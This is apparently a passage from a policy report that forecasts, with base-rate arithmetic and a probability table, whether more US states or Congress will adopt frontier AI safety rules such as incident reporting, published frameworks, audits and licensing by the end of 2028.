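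Parts of the idea survived in other forms. Connecticut amended its privacy law to cover more automated decisions, and California's privacy regulator did something similar by regulation. In 2026, legislators in at least eight states proposed a right to appeal against an automated decision. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan expect more bills to include this right. A forecast about "laws like Colorado's" would miss this partial copying.

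### The chance of another frontier AI law

The simplest forecast treats every state as equally likely to act. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and two of the other 49 states, New York and Illinois, enacted similar laws in the next 14 months. Those 49 states over 14 months make about 57 state-years, so the rate is 2 ÷ 57, or about 3.5% per state-year. The chance that at least one of the 47 remaining states follows within a year is

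1 − (1 − 0.035)⁴⁷ ≈ 0.8, or about 80%

It is unclear whether New York followed California, because its legislature had passed its own bill before California acted. Excluding New York halves the rate and lowers the chance to about 55%. But New York replaced most of its bill's text with California's, so it seems fair to count it as half a follower, which gives a chance of about 70%.

The choice about New York matters less than the small number of cases. Two adoptions in 57 state-years are compatible with any annual adoption rate from about 0.4% to 13% per state. Another law within a year would have an 18% chance at the low end of that range and be almost certain at the high end.

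If other states had been copying Colorado's law at 3.5% per state-year, the chance of seeing no copies by the end of 2025 would have been about 6%. Frontier AI laws are therefore probably spreading faster than Colorado's law did, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

#### Later adoptions

AEI still counted three states with such a law in late October 2026. Few legislatures meet in the autumn, so the lack of a fourth law since July is fairly uninformative. The spring of 2027 will be much more useful. If no state follows by the end of June, the simple calculation's estimate for the following year falls from 80% to about two-thirds, and if one does, it stays at about 80%.

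#### Political similarity

DellaVigna and Kim found that party control has become the best predictor of which state copies which, and Democrats controlled all three states when they enacted their frontier AI laws. The following estimate assumes that only Democratic-controlled states will pass such laws. In 2026, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in about 15 states besides California. Two of those 15 states adopted laws in 14 months, a rate of about 11% per state per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the remaining 13 follows within a year is 79%.

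Allowing for party helps a forecaster identify which states are more likely to act, but it hardly changes the chance that at least one will. A change in the number of such states would matter more. With five more of them, the chance would be 89%.

Some Republican states may also adopt frontier AI rules. In the 2026 session, frontier AI bills were pending in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which lean heavily Republican, also required developers to publish plans for protecting children. Voters care about child safety but mostly ignore frontier AI, so combining the two may be the most promising way for frontier rules to win support from both parties. By October, however, Illinois was the only one of the six states that had passed a frontier AI law, whereas nearly half of the states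 that considered chatbot bills had passed one.

#### Session calendars

Most state legislatures do their work between January and June. The 14 months after California's law included one such season, and the next 12 will too, so the simple calculation slightly understates how much lawmaking is ahead. If we count by season, two followers among 49 states gives 86% instead of 80%.

All 50 legislatures meet in 2027, including those of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which skip even-numbered years. But in most states, bills left over from 2026 expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Some of the new bills will carry over into 2028 and pass only then.

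### Bills that would override the states

Congress could end the copying by passing a federal law. Legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and several proposals would override state laws.

In November 2025, Republicans were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. It was not their first attempt, and state laws remained enforceable. The main proposals of 2026 offered more in return:

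- A bipartisan House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, would set national standards for frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.
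- A Senate draft in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Any of these would probably reduce the number of states passing frontier AI laws while extending the contents of those laws to all 50 states at once. Forecasts of state adoptions and of which safety duties apply to developers could therefore move in opposite directions. The effect would also depend on the wording. A ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" would clearly block frontier AI laws but might well allow a rule about what a chatbot tells a child.

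Three states may be enough to prompt Congress to act. In Connor and Clauset's data, the number of states that had a policy when it became national was spread so evenly that roughly one in 16 of the policies that became national did so with three states or fewer. A policy may be more likely than most to do this if rich, determined companies are asking for one national rule.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. An override of state AI laws with nothing in return therefore looks unlikely, and President Trump can veto a bill that he thinks is too strict. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard. But Congress passes very few AI bills. A reasonable estimate is a 10% chance that Congress overrides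 state frontier AI laws by the end of 2027, and 25% by the end of 2028.

The threat of an override could also discourage state legislators, or it could push them to act sooner, as it did the North Carolina towns that passed smoking rules before the state's deadline. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker treated federal inaction as a reason to go ahead, saying before he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

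The estimated chance that at least one more state enacts a frontier AI law by early December 2027 remains about 70%. The fuller calendar raises the estimate a little, but the risk of federal action and the poor record of pending bills offset that increase.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts below require duties to be in force, because passing a law shouldn't be enough to count as a success. This requirement makes a large difference because the delay after signing varies. California's frontier AI law took effect three months after the governor signed it, but New York's takes a little over a year, and Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. A law signed in the summer of 2028 will probably take effect too late to count.

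The forecast for published frameworks starts with the chance that another state enacts a frontier AI law by the end of 2027, which is about 74% if New York counts as half a follower. Colorado's experience suggests reducing this by about a quarter for delays, repeals and lawsuits, which leaves 55%. The possibility of a federal law, or of a 2028 state law that takes effect quickly, raises the forecast to 60%.

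The probabilities in the table are this report's own estimates. Each test applies to the situation on 31 December 2028 and counts only duties that an authority could enforce that day.

| Measure | Likely adopters | Probability | Main mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelling | US states; countries passing general AI laws, such as Brazil | 85% | Emulation | At least two more states or countries than in December 2026 require AI companies to label or mark AI-generated content |
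| Incident reporting | Massachusetts and other Democratic states; Congress; Britain | 70% | Emulation, with some learning from 2027 | Developers of advanced models must report serious incidents in a fourth US state, under US federal law, or in Britain, Japan or South Korea |
| Published frameworks | Massachusetts and other Democratic states; Congress | 60% | Emulation, helped by developers' wish for uniform rules | Developers must publish and follow a framework in a fourth US state or under US federal law |
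| Computing thresholds | The same as for frameworks | 55% | Emulation, through copied text | A safety duty depends on a computing threshold in a fourth US state or under US federal law |
| Institutes with legal powers | Britain; the United States | 30% | Reaction to incidents, with little diffusion | A national testing body outside the EU can compel a developer to give it access to a model |
| Outside audits | California, New York or Michigan; Congress | 20% | Learning, if Illinois's audits go well; otherwise emulation | Yearly outside audits are compulsory in a second US state or under US federal law |
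| Licensing | Congress | 5% | None; competition works against it | A developer in the United States, Britain or Japan needs official permission to release an advanced model |

Some of these seven forecasts are linked. One frontier AI law would usually include a framework duty, incident reporting and a computing threshold, so those three are likely to succeed or fail together. Thresholds are slightly less likely than frameworks because a legislature might define covered models another way. Incident reporting is more likely than either because it can also arrive alone or through another country's law.

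Outside audits rank low mainly because of timing. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) names yearly independent audits as one of the law's two main requirements, but they begin about 18 months after Pritzker signed it. If another state copied the law in mid-2027 with the same delay, its audits would begin just before the deadline. Legislators who want to see the results of Illinois's audits first will have to wait until at least 2029. The audit requirement has about a 75% chance of being in force in Illinois at the end of 2028, since Congress or a court could still block it.

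The estimate for institutes depends heavily on Britain's proposed power to inspect and test AI systems. If Parliament approves the power, ministers could give it to an existing cybersecurity regulator instead of the AI Security Institute. That would be real oversight of developers, but it would not meet the estimate's criterion for institutes.

Licensing gets a 5% chance of spreading. The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would not require approval for every release. California and New York both considered a milder step than licensing, a ban on releasing models that were too risky, but neither kept the ban. The White House has been deciding who may use some new models, but no statute requires developers to get its permission. The test excludes China because its approval system for public AI services predates all of these laws and owes little to them.

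Published forecasts on the same questions are mostly general expectations without probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want safety tests before release and reports of serious incidents within their borders. The expectation about reports fits the high estimate for incident reporting, although governments that want reports may not require them. The expectation about tests would need something closer to licensing than the table suggests is likely. In 2025, Gluck and colleagues predicted that frontier models, chatbots and health-related AI would remain central in 2026. They were right about chatbots and partly right about frontier models, on which several states considered bills and one passed a law.

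California's first public summary of incident reports, due on 1 January 2027, may be the next evidence to change these estimates. If it describes serious incidents the public didn't know about, incident reporting becomes easier to defend in other states, and the 70% estimate is probably too low. An almost empty summary would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents happened or that the law's definition was too narrow to catch them.
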